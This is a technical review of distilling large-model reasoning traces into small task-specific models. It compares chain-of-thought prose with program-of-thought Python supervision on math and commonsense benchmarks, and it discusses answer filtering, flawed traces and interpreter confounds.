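# Distilling LLM reasoning traces into small task-specific models: chain-of-thought versus program-of-thought supervision

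## How reasoning traces train a small model

Knowledge distillation trains a small machine-learning model (the student) to reproduce what a larger one (the teacher) does. With large language models (LLMs), the main motive is cost. Some of the teachers in this literature have hundreds of billions of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts, and need banks of specialized processors. A student with a billion parameters or fewer runs on one ordinary graphics card. The student cannot match its teacher on every kind of task, but on a single kind, such as school word problems, it can recover a good part of the teacher's accuracy if it learns from enough worked solutions.

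A reasoning trace is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes between a question and its answer. In a chain-of-thought (CoT) trace, the steps are ordinary sentences, and the model does the arithmetic in the text. In a program-of-thought (PoT) trace, the steps are executable code, usually Python, and an interpreter runs the code to produce the answer. A student can learn from either format, but it is hard to find out which works better because they differ in more than their wording.

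### From the teacher's solutions to a tested student

The procedure starts with a set of questions with known answers. The researcher puts a few worked examples into the teacher's prompt and adds a new question, which the teacher answers in the same format. The teacher's weights do not change. Examples in prose lead to CoT traces, and examples in Python lead to PoT traces. For *PaD* (program-aided distillation), Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2023) wrote four Python examples by hand and gave them to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, used no examples. They gave a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 each question with only an instruction to think step by step, partly because eight worked examples in every prompt would have made each trace about eight times as expensive.

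A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and can draw at random from that distribution, so repeated runs can give different solutions to the same question. Researchers use this to enlarge the training set. Ho and colleagues sampled up to 64 traces per question. Zhu and colleagues collected about 45,900 usable programs from eight rounds of sampling with different examples in the prompt, compared with about 5,900 from a single round.

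Next, the researcher discards traces that fail some check and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned general language, and often code, from a large body of text. The student then answers test questions that were not in its training data. The researcher takes a CoT student's final answer from its text and runs a PoT student's program to get its answer. The score is the share of answers that match the reference answers. In some experiments, the student produces several solutions and the researcher takes the most frequent answer, which is called majority voting or self-consistency.

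Six sets of questions come up again and again:

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school math word problems that take several steps | Number |
| SVAMP | Simple word problems with varied structure and wording | Number |
| ASDiv | Elementary word problems of many types | Number |
| MultiArith | Short word problems that need more than one arithmetic operation | Number |
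| MATH | Problems from high-school mathematics competitions | Number or expression |
| StrategyQA | Commonsense questions that combine several unstated facts | Yes or no |

Many experiments take their training questions only from GSM8K, then use SVAMP, ASDiv and MultiArith as out-of-domain tests, meaning datasets that supplied no training traces. The strongest models solved nearly all of GSM8K years ago, so this report uses early student scores on these datasets, many of them below 50%, to compare trace formats and not to measure the current level of AI.

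### The training loss

Fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For one question x and one trace made of tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log p_S(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

where p_S is the probability that the student assigns to a token. At each position the student receives the question and all of the teacher's tokens up to that point, and it computes a probability for the token that the teacher actually wrote next. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, and certainty adds nothing. Because the logarithms add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole trace, lowering L is the same as making the student more likely to write that trace from beginning to end.

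The formula is the same for prose and code. It has no term for correctness, so if the teacher made a multiplication error, training makes the small model more likely to repeat it. Any quality control has to happen before training, when the traces are chosen.

An older distillation objective measures, at every position, the divergence between the teacher's whole probability distribution over the next token and the student's. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025) present it alongside the trace loss in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*. Computing it requires the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which companies that sell access to their models often do not release. In *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration*, Lei, Tan and colleagues (2025) call this black-box access, meaning that researchers can see a model's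 outputs but not its logits, the raw scores from which it computes its probabilities. The trace loss works under black-box access because it needs only the teacher's text and the student's own probabilities.

Something does get lost. If the teacher gave 60% to one continuation and 30% to another, a single trace records only the one that came up. Sampling many traces recovers part of the rest. Averaged over traces x ↦ r drawn from the teacher, the loss equals

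E[L] = H(p_T) + KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

where H(p_T) is the entropy of the teacher's distribution over traces, which the student cannot affect, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's. With enough samples, then, plain text pulls the student toward the teacher's full distribution. If the researcher filters the traces, the target becomes the teacher's distribution over those traces that pass.

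A known weakness of the loss is that the student always continues from the teacher's tokens during training but from its own at test time. One early deviation can then put it in a position that no training trace covered. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, try to reduce this mismatch by choosing corrections that the student can probably reproduce. They keep the same loss and still describe training on a teacher's solutions as the prevailing approach.

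### One problem in both formats

Suppose a shop receives 17 boxes of 24 pens each and returns 39 pens to the supplier. How many pens does it keep? A CoT trace might read:

> The shop receives 17 boxes with 24 pens in each, so it has 17 × 24 = 398 pens. It returns 39 of them, which leaves 398 − 39 = 359. The answer is 359.

The plan is right and the subtraction is right, but 17 × 24 is 408, and the slip carries through to the end. A PoT trace for the same question could be:

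```python
boxes = 17
pens_per_box = 24
pens_returned = 39
pens_received = boxes * pens_per_box
answer = pens_received - pens_returned
print(answer)
```

The interpreter prints 369, the correct answer. The model that wrote this program selected the same two operations in the same order as the model that wrote the prose, but the interpreter did the multiplication.

Researchers first used this division of labor to prompt large models, and only later to train small ones. *PAL* (program-aided language models; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proposed it within days of each other that November, and the name comes from the second paper. Both groups worked mainly with Codex, an OpenAI model for code. Chen and colleagues argued that language models make arithmetic errors, cannot reliably solve complicated equations and are inefficient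 at repetition. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, it gets a chain of 50 additions right less than 1% of the time, whereas a program expresses all 50 in a short loop.

On GSM8K, Codex solved 63.1% of problems with Chen and colleagues' CoT prompts and 71.6% with their PoT prompts. Correcting the arithmetic in the CoT text with an external calculator raised CoT accuracy only to 65.4%, which the paper attributes to the rigid way the calculator's results had to be inserted into the text. Gao and colleagues found a similar gap, with 65.6% for CoT and 72.0% for PoT. When they replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, CoT accuracy fell to 23.1% and PoT accuracy to 61.2%. They inspected 25 CoT solutions in both versions and found nearly identical reasoning in 16 of them, which suggests that calculation errors were the main cause of the drop.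 Without the interpreter, when Codex had to work out the result of its own code, it solved only 23.2% of the original problems.

Programs do not suit every task. On the algebra dataset AQuA, Chen and colleagues found that PoT brought the largest gains on equations, iteration, symbolic manipulation and combinatorics, and made little difference on plain arithmetic, probability and geometry. They doubted that PoT was the best choice for commonsense questions such as those in StrategyQA, though they did not test it. Gao and colleagues found that CoT beat programs on GSM8K with text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model with weak coding ability, so programs may also be the worse choice for a small student that codes poorly.

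### Filters and the traces that slip through

The simplest check is the answer filter, which keeps only traces whose final answer matches the known one. It would remove the prose solution to the pens problem. An execution filter applies only to programs and keeps those that run without error. It catches mistakes such as misspelled variables and bad syntax, but it is weak on its own because a program that adds the boxes to the pens still runs. Researchers often combine it with an answer filter. Zhu and colleagues did so in PaD, assuming that a program with a wrong reasoning step never returns the right answer.

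That assumption fails on very small examples. Take two bags with two apples in each:

```python
bags = 2
apples_per_bag = 2
answer = bags + apples_per_bag
print(answer)
```

The program prints 4, the correct answer, so it passes both filters. But it adds where it should multiply. With three bags of five apples it would print 8 instead of 15, and a student trained on it would learn the wrong operation.

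A trace like this, with a correct answer and wrong steps, is a false-positive trace. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identifies four kinds of flaw in such traces: jumps in the reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and misread concepts. It also points out that makers of synthetic training data often filter by the final answer alone. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds numerical coincidence, which is similar to the error in the apples program. In its example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which happens to be right.

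How often a trace reaches the correct answer despite a wrong step depends heavily on the difficulty of the question. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), annotators with doctoral-level mathematics training checked each step of solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found a wrong step in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Filtering traces by their final answer is therefore fairly safe on grade-school word problems and quite unsafe on competition mathematics. These counts cover prose solutions, and the rates may differ for programs.

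The form of the answer also affects how well filtering by final answer removes unsound traces. Faulty reasoning rarely produces a number such as 369 by luck, but it gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question half the time. If half of a teacher's StrategyQA traces reach the right answer through sound reasoning and the other half give random answers, one in three of the traces that pass the filter is a false positive. Ho and colleagues found a similar problem on Date Understanding, a multiple-choice test about calendar dates, where 27.6% of the teacher's completions with correct answers contained reasoning errors. Their ablations suggest that such traces can still help a student.

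Stronger models make fewer of these errors, but they still make some. Mang and colleagues gave leading models of 2025 32 problems that a small baseline model had answered correctly only through bad reasoning. GPT-5 used bad reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini did so in 12 of its 25. These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary questions because the problems were chosen for having produced this error in the baseline model.

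A judge model, usually another LLM, can check the steps themselves by reading the whole trace and marking it as valid or identifying the first mistake. Lei and colleagues first filter traces by their answers, then use a judge model to remove those with spurious steps. Some researchers instead train a process reward model, which scores each step. Neither kind of model was dependable in two studies of models from 2024 or earlier. Zheng and colleagues found that the process reward models then available typically failed to generalize to problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and Wang and colleagues got unsatisfactory results when they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to detect false positives. *HEAL* (2026) uses the much newer GPT-5.4 to audit samples of distilled traces, with instructions to check that the reasoning is valid and not just the final answer.

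Rerunning a program with different inputs provides another check that prose does not allow. Semantic parsing, the older field of turning sentences into executable commands, has long dealt with spurious programs, which *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (2023) defines as programs whose meaning is wrong but whose result is right. The survey *Toward Code Generation* (2021) describes detecting them by changing the context slightly and running the program again, since a spurious program will generally then give a wrong answer. For the apples program, changing 2 and 2 to 3 and 5 is enough to expose the error. This check requires either the answer to the changed question or other programs for comparison.

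### Two differences at once

PoT and CoT students are trained on different traces, but the PoT student also has an interpreter at test time. This is the main difficulty in evaluating almost all of the evidence on trace formats. In the pens problem, the CoT student has to find the right operations and then multiply 17 by 24, while the PoT student only has to find the operations. If the PoT student scores ten points higher, the program format may have taught it to set up problems better, or both students may set them up equally well and the PoT student may score higher because the interpreter does the arithmetic.

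A comparison that keeps the teacher, student model and source questions the same and changes only the trace format does not separate these explanations, because switching from prose to code also adds an interpreter. Separating them requires extra conditions, such as giving the CoT student a calculator or making the PoT student predict the output of its own code. The distinction matters a good deal for any claim that code is better teaching material than prose, but hardly matters to someone who wants a cheap, accurate system and can run Python alongside the model, because they get the full gain whatever its source.

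Filtering and earlier training can further confound the comparison. Only program traces can be filtered by execution, so the two students may learn from different numbers of traces and different questions, even when the researcher started from the same list. A student already trained on a lot of Python also has an advantage in program-of-thought that doesn't come from the teacher's traces.

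## Training on chain-of-thought text: Fine-tune-CoT and later tests

Student models trained only on prose reasoning are the baseline for any claim about training on programs. Fine-tune-CoT, which Ho and colleagues published in December 2022, is the simplest method of this kind. The researchers compare each student with a copy of the same model trained only on questions and answers. This comparison matters because small models can learn some tasks without seeing any reasoning.

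### How Fine-tune-CoT works

Ho and colleagues prompted the teacher, usually the GPT-3 version text-davinci-002, twice for each question. The first prompt told it to think step by step, and it wrote up to 128 tokens of reasoning. The second repeated the first prompt and the reasoning, then added "Therefore, the answer is" for the teacher to complete. The researchers filtered the traces by their answers and turned each remaining one into a training pair. The input was the question and a short separator, and the output was the reasoning, an arrow, the answer and an end marker. Using symbols instead of stock phrases saves tokens every time the student runs.

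The main students were three versions of GPT-3 with 0.3, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Each student trained on one of twelve datasets. Most were small, such as MultiArith with 420 training questions and Date Understanding with 258, but GSM8K had 7,473. OpenAI's fees for the whole project came to $1,981, mostly for running the teacher.

Ho and colleagues call training on several traces per question "diverse reasoning". They sampled 64 traces per question for MultiArith and SVAMP and eight for most other tasks. The extra traces give the student new wordings and new ways to reach the same answers, but no new questions. Because of the cost, they did not try it on GSM8K or the other large datasets.

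### Symbolic tasks, arithmetic and common sense

The table gives test accuracy in percent. In Coin Flip, the student determines whether a coin is still heads up after people flip it or leave it alone. In Last Letter, it joins the last letters of several names. In Shuffled Objects, it works out who ends up with what after three people swap objects. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

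| Task | Random guess | Teacher | 0.3B, answers only | 0.3B, CoT | 6.7B, answers only | 6.7B, CoT | 6.7B, several CoT traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Flip | 50.0 | 92.7 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 72.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Last Letter | 0.0 | 56.0 | 28.7 | 50.7 | 32.7 | 52.7 | 62.0 |
| Shuffled Objects | 33.3 | 50.2 | 32.4 | 49.3 | 33.8 | 64.4 | 73.3 |
| Date Understanding | 17.1 | 73.9 | 23.4 | 17.1 | 14.4 | 60.4 | 83.8 |
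| MultiArith | 0.0 | 78.9 | 8.9 | 6.1 | 15.0 | 33.3 | 53.3 |
| SVAMP | 0.0 | 64.7 | 7.7 | 5.0 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 30.3 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 40.3 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 6.8 | not run |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0 | 61.8 | 51.7 | 32.7 | 76.2 | 56.8 | not run |
| StrategyQA | 50.0 | 53.6 | 60.4 | 52.6 | 65.2 | 55.0 | 58.2 |

The smallest CoT student scored 99.3% on coin flips and 3.1% on GSM8K. The answer-only student of the same size scored 100% on coin flips, so that task doesn't show a benefit from traces. Last Letter and Shuffled Objects provide better evidence, since traces raised the 0.3B student's scores by 22 and 17 points, respectively. Traces probably helped because they record intermediate results, such as who holds which ball after each swap, that the student can use in later steps.

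On all three arithmetic datasets in the table, the 0.3B student did slightly worse when trained on traces than on answers alone. The 6.7B student gained a lot from traces on MultiArith, but on SVAMP it needed 64 traces per question to beat the answer-only student. Ho and colleagues found in sampled outputs that many arithmetic errors were mistakes in calculation rather than in the plan. For example, one student correctly set up the sum 43 + 24 but gave 77 as the result. Training on several traces reduced misreadings of the question, but calculation errors remained fairly frequent.

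The benefit of traces also depends on the student's architecture. After training on answers alone, a T5 model with 60 million parameters scored 80.2% on Date Understanding, while the 6.7B GPT-3 student scored 14.4%. T5 processes the whole question in both directions before it answers, whereas each token in GPT-3 can draw only on earlier ones. Ho and colleagues suggest that a written trace partly makes up for this limitation by repeating key information.

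### What flawed traces and shared templates do to the scores

Ho and colleagues also tested how the teacher's flawed traces for Date Understanding affect a student. The answer filter passed 170 traces, and a manual check left 123. The 6.7B student scored 60.4% when trained with all 170 traces, 55.0% with the 123 sound ones and 50.5% with a random 123 of the 170. Sound traces were therefore better than the same number of randomly chosen ones, but training on all the traces, including the flawed ones, worked best. The order was the same for the 1.3B student. The test has only 111 questions, so the gaps between the 6.7B scores are six and five questions, and the result comes from a setting with very little data. A researcher who can sample more traces can replace the discarded ones.

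Student models also reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. On a GSM8K question about what remains of a $6,000 salary after expenses, one student calculated a quarter of the salary as $300 and a third as $150, then changed a $700 payment to $350, which happened to be the correct answer. Ho and colleagues found that correct answers to GSM8K questions were usually right only by chance, so even the scores of 3% to 7% overstate what these students learned.

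Many of the datasets contain groups of questions built on one template, and a random split puts questions from the same group in both the training and test sets. When the researchers kept each template on one side of the split, the 6.7B student's accuracy fell from 34.4% to 21.4% on MultiArith and from 60.4% to 49.1% on Date Understanding. Those scores are still well above what the same model scored when prompted without fine-tuning, so the student had learned more than the templates.

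### A larger student and a calculator

Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, got much better results on GSM8K with a larger student, the 11-billion-parameter T5 XXL. Their main teacher was Google's PaLM 540B. They gave it eight worked examples and the correct answer to each question before it wrote its solution. This hint raised the share of GSM8K questions that PaLM answered correctly from 60.0% to 79.4%. When they compared some of the traces, they found that most of the gain came from corrected steps, rather than from PaLM copying the answer onto the end of a bad solution. They then kept only the solutions that reached the correct answer, which left 5,337 of 6,725 training questions.

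T5 XXL scored 8.11% on GSM8K after training on answers and 21.99% after training on PaLM's traces. Its accuracy rose to 38.21% when a calculator recomputed every equation in its text and carried the corrected results forward. The calculator added 16 points, more than the 14 points from the traces, but it raised PaLM's own score only from 56.9% to 58.6%. A student can evidently learn to set up many problems whose arithmetic it gets wrong, so an interpreter alone could give a PoT student a large lead over a CoT student.

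The number of traces also mattered. The student reached 11.2% with 1,067 of PaLM's traces and 6.3% with 213, which is less than the answer-only student scored. It reached 19.9% with human-written solutions to all 6,725 questions, slightly less than with PaLM's full set of traces, which was smaller.

Results outside arithmetic were weaker. Magister and colleagues write that CoT training raised StrategyQA accuracy from 68.12% to 71.98%, but in their results table the higher score belongs to a student trained on the dataset's own human-written reasoning. The student trained on PaLM's traces scored 67.15%, below the answer-only baseline. Students trained on two coin flips were also tested on three and four. Training on traces raised accuracy on three flips from 13.1% to 86.7% but lowered it on four from 73.8% to 70.5%. On longer versions of Last Letter, students scored zero with or without traces.

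### Detail, format and choice of teacher

By 2025 researchers had better student models and could vary the traces more systematically. In *Unveiling the Key Factors for Distilling Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one that proposed program-of-thought prompting) trained seven students of 0.56 to 3 billion parameters on seven datasets. They showed the teacher models the correct answers and asked for solutions at six levels of detail.

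More detailed traces improved accuracy only up to a point. On GSM8K, the accuracy of BLOOM 3B, an older and weaker student, rose from 18.2% at the lowest level of detail to 23.8% at the third, then fell to 20.9% at the sixth. Accuracy for Google's Gemma 2B rose from 49.7% to 53.4% at the third level and changed little at higher levels. To test whether length alone explained the gain, Chen and colleagues padded the least detailed traces with repeated text until they were as long as level-five traces. Padding lowered Gemma 2B's accuracy from 47.6% to 46.6%, while real level-five traces gave 52.9%.

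GPT-4o rewrote the same solutions in three other formats for comparison, with instructions to keep the steps unchanged. Least-to-most splits a problem into subquestions and answers each in turn. Rephrase-and-respond restates the question at greater length before solving it. Symbolic CoT names variables and writes the steps with equations and logical symbols. The table shows accuracy for three student models on GSM8K and OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test.

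| Format | GSM8K: BLOOM 3B | GSM8K: Gemma 2B | GSM8K: Llama 3.2 3B | OpenBookQA: BLOOM 3B | OpenBookQA: Gemma 2B | OpenBookQA: Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CoT | 22.5 | 53.4 | 62.3 | 54.9 | 69.9 | 78.8 |
| Least-to-most | 21.9 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 53.2 | 68.3 | 78.3 |
| Rephrase-and-respond | 20.0 | 52.0 | 63.0 | 56.4 | 72.7 | 82.0 |
| Symbolic CoT | 19.3 | 47.1 | 58.9 | 41.1 | 61.8 | 72.1 |

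Symbolic CoT lowered scores by 3 to 14 points in these six cases, so Chen and colleagues' conclusion that format has little effect on small students fits only the three prose formats. None of the formats was an executable program, so the results don't show whether Python would do better or worse than prose.

Symbolic CoT resembles a program without an interpreter, so the model has to carry out the calculations itself. In one problem, a woman uses some of her eggs for breakfast and baking and sells the rest for $2 each. BLOOM 3B correctly computed that R, the number of eggs left, was 9, and correctly wrote her earnings as R × 2. It then substituted 13 for R and answered 26 instead of 18. Python would have used the stored value of 9, so the poor results for symbolic CoT are weak evidence against program traces.

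The most accurate traces did not always produce the best student. Students learned mathematics better from LLM traces than from human-written solutions, even though the human solutions were nearly always correct. For StrategyQA, human explanations worked better. Ho and colleagues had earlier found that better teachers produced better students. The results probably differ because Ho and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-3 that varied widely in ability, whereas the three LLM teachers in the later study were all competent and had seen the correct answers.

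### Long traces and strong teachers

Reasoning models write long CoT traces with false starts, checks and corrections, and it was unclear whether a small student could learn from such text at all. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) used the 7,500 training problems of MATH to compare long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen group, with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A separate experiment compared a 72-billion-parameter teacher with a 3-billion-parameter one. In each comparison, they trained only on problems both teachers had solved. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

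| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

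Every student of up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, but the weaker teacher was better only for students of up to 1.5 billion. Some margins are tiny. AIME 2024, one of the five benchmarks, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it raises the average by almost 0.7 points, which is more than the gap between long and short traces for Llama 3.2 3B.

Li and colleagues describe one student that was trained on long traces and repeated itself without stopping. They recommend mixing one part long traces with four parts short ones, which brought Qwen2.5 3B to 45.9%. Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found in *MI-Distillation* that short traces worked better for Qwen2.5 students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, though long traces were marginally better at 7 billion. They then made intermediate teachers by averaging the weights of an ordinary model and a reasoning model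 in different proportions. Students with 3 billion parameters usually learned most from one of these blends, whose traces were longer than the ordinary model's but shorter than the reasoning model's.

All of these comparisons leave out how well the students did before training. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) used Li and colleagues' published code and data to measure that baseline for the Qwen students. These students had already gone through extensive instruction training, and further training on the teacher's solutions lowered their scores in most cases. Much of the table above therefore compares how far scores fell. Kajitsuka and colleagues also attribute most of the benefit of mixing traces to a difference in training settings that led to fewer updates of the student's weights.

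They then ran a test closer to practical use, in which each teacher contributed every problem it had solved. They chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection on which earlier language models did poorly, where teachers outscored untrained students by more than 30 points. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, training helped on 11 tasks, and on eight of these the smallest students tended to learn more from the smaller teacher. With long and short traces, the corresponding pattern appeared on only two of ten tasks. Where one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did as well or better, mainly because it supplied more correct traces. Most of these results come from single runs on small test sets, and when the researchers repeated four tasks with three random seeds, weaker teachers had no consistent advantage. A weaker teacher is therefore worth trying for a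 very small student, but there is no general reason to prefer one.

### When written reasoning helps

Training a student to write out its reasoning can also make it less accurate than training it on answers alone. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (not the group behind PaD), trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, with and without explanations from gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected 20,000 examples per task, filtered the explanations by answer and took a majority vote over ten samples at test time. Explanations raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of the four mathematics datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks, including sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection. In general, the worse the student did after training on answers alone, the more it gained from explanations. The same pattern of gains and losses appeared with other students and with explanations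 from stronger models.

Access to the teacher's token probabilities makes little difference here. In *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models*, Do, Doddipatla and Knill (2025) trained a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen student to match the probabilities of a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The student's average score on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 17.8% to 23.1% without written reasoning in the training data and to 24.4% with it. On some tasks, such as evaluating Boolean expressions, the reasoning lowered the score. The 1.3-point difference in the averages is hard to interpret because the paper reports the best result among the saved versions of each student.

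The case for chain-of-thought over program-of-thought supervision is strongest for questions that require no computation. One StrategyQA question asks whether frost is common at some college commencements. A Python program could store a few claims about ceremonies and weather in variables and print "yes", but the interpreter could not check any of those claims. In prose, the student model can state the relevant facts, qualify them and weigh them against each other, but it must still have learned those facts. The student that Ho and colleagues tested on this question defined both terms correctly but gave the wrong answer, "no".

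Newer student models sometimes benefit from CoT training on commonsense questions. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.2 3B scored 55.5% on StrategyQA after training on answers alone and between 62.8% and 68.6% after training on CoT, depending on the level of detail. On CommonsenseQA, its score rose from 62.0% to at least 70.7%, although Gemma 2B did slightly worse with CoT than without. A CoT student is also simpler to deploy than one that writes programs, because it doesn't need an isolated environment for running untrusted code. A misspelled word in its reasoning usually does no harm, while a misspelled variable can stop a program before it produces an answer.

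## Replacing text with programs: Program-aided Distillation

A misspelled variable stops a program, so researchers can find some faulty traces just by running them. Program-aided distillation (PaD), which Zhu and colleagues presented at the NAACL computational linguistics conference in June 2024, relies on such checks. The students are three versions of CodeT5, a relative of T5 pretrained on source code, with 60, 220 and 770 million parameters. The largest solved 44.9% of GSM8K, compared with 17.8% for LLaMA-1 13B, a general-purpose model from Meta with 17 times as many parameters. The student's score depends heavily on the amount of training data: with about one program per question, it scored 21.7%, and its CoT counterpart scored 13.46%.

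### Building the training set

The teacher's prompt contains four hand-written examples, each a question followed by a Python function called `solution()`. The function stores the quantities from the question in named variables, combines them line by line and returns the result. About 75% of the programs that Zhu and colleagues collected from gpt-3.5-turbo returned the right answer, and fewer than 10% had syntax errors. Most of the rejected programs therefore ran but returned a wrong number, so filtering by answer removed more programs than filtering by execution alone would have.

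Augmentation, the eight rounds of sampling with different examples, produced about six usable programs for each GSM8K training question. Some sets of examples have a comment on nearly every line and others have none. The 220M student did as well with 90% of the programs as with all of them.

### Self-refinement and step-wise beam search

PaD also trains the student to repair broken programs, which Zhu and colleagues call self-refinement. To make the training examples, they convert a correct program into its abstract syntax tree, where every variable name, operation and statement is a node. They alter a node, turn the tree back into code and run it to collect the error message. In the pens program from the first section, replacing one use of `pens_per_box` with an undefined name produces a NameError. Using a variable before it has a value produces an UnboundLocalError, and a misplaced `return`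 produces a SyntaxError.

The student's input is then the question, a special marker and the broken program, and its target is the original correct program. For ordinary training questions, nothing follows the marker, so the same loss trains one student to write programs and to repair them. At test time, a program that fails can go back to the student for another attempt.

The interpreter reports all of these injected errors. But a student that adds where it should multiply gets no error message, and at test time no known answer is available to check against. Self-refinement can therefore raise the share of programs that run, but it cannot directly correct a bad plan.

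The second addition changes how the student generates a program. Ordinary beam search extends several partial outputs token by token and keeps the most probable ones. Zhu and colleagues compare whole lines of code instead. For a question x and a program with lines r₁ to r_T, the score is

E(r₁, …, r_T) = ∏ₜ P_S(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) · ψ(rₜ | x)

where P_S is the student's probability for a line and ψ measures how well that line matches the question. To compute ψ, a separate pretrained model turns the line and the question into vectors, called embeddings, that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. ψ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In practice, the researchers add this line-level score to the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities.

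The score favors lines that concern the same things as the question, which does not guarantee that they are correct. The expressions `bags + apples_per_bag` and `bags * apples_per_bag` mention the same quantities, so their embeddings are probably very similar. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that ψ does not measure whether one line follows logically from another, and they had no reference for estimating this during generation.

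The paper's worked example of the benefit of step-wise beam search is also unconvincing. The task is to find how many of 7,995 cookies are chocolate chip, given that 2,595 are rainbow, 3,075 are oatmeal, and the rest are chocolate chip. The paper marks the program from ordinary generation as wrong, with an output of 0, and the one from step-wise beam search as right, with an output of 2,325. But as printed, both programs return 2,325, because the first subtracts the sum of the two known kinds from the total and the second subtracts them one at a time.

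### The headline score and the matched comparison

The table shows GSM8K accuracy in percent for the three CodeT5 students. "Answers only" is ordinary fine-tuning without reasoning traces.

| Student | Before training | Answers only | CoT, 7.4K traces | PaD, 5.9K programs | PaD, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 1.1 | 3.8 | 9.7 | 13.0 | 32.2 |
| 220M | 0.8 | 6.3 | 10.95 | 15.7 | 39.4 |
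| 770M | 2.9 | 7.5 | 13.46 | 21.7 | 44.9 |

Augmented PaD beat training on answers alone by 28 to 37 points, but distillation without programs can produce gains at least as large. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B scored 3.43% on GSM8K after training on questions and answers, and between 51.75% and 54.78% after training on traces from three commercial models.

Comparing the CoT column with the unaugmented PaD column comes closest to testing the trace format. Programs were ahead by 3.3 points for the smallest student, 4.75 for the middle one and 8.24 for the largest. The smallest gap is about 43 test questions, so it is unlikely to be due to the choice of test questions. The difference between unaugmented and augmented PaD is much larger, at 19 to 24 points.

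No CodeT5 student was trained on eight rounds of CoT traces, so these results don't show how much CoT would gain from the same augmentation. The nearest comparison is *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), which Zhu and colleagues use as a baseline. Fu and colleagues sampled 40 CoT solutions per GSM8K question from code-davinci-002, a version of Codex, and kept about 130,000 with correct answers. Their student, a 760M FlanT5 (a T5 model already trained to follow instructions), scored 20.2%. That is less than half the augmented PaD score at almost the same model size, but the teachers and students differed and the CoT student had no calculator.

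The augmented students also did well on the out-of-domain tests. The 770M student scored 52.5% on ASDiv, 51.0% on SVAMP and 81.7% on MultiArith, while the FlanT5 student scored 23.8%, 20.4% and 38.5%. Comparisons with much larger models need more care. The PaD paper states that its 770M student outperforms Codex on GSM8K and MultiArith, but its results table lists Codex at 71.9% on GSM8K. The table lists Codex at only 44.0% on MultiArith, but Fu and colleagues measured 95.8% for code-davinci-002 with CoT prompts.

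### What else differs between the two students

The interpreter could explain the whole gap between the CoT and unaugmented PaD students. In an experiment by Magister and colleagues, a calculator multiplied a CoT student's GSM8K score by 1.74. The same proportional gain would raise the CodeT5 students' CoT scores to about 16.9%, 19.0% and 23.4%, all higher than the PaD scores without augmentation. This estimate is rough because the earlier student was 14 times as large as the biggest CodeT5 and may have set up more problems correctly. Still, Zhu and colleagues did not test a CoT student with a calculator, so their result can't be credited to better reasoning.

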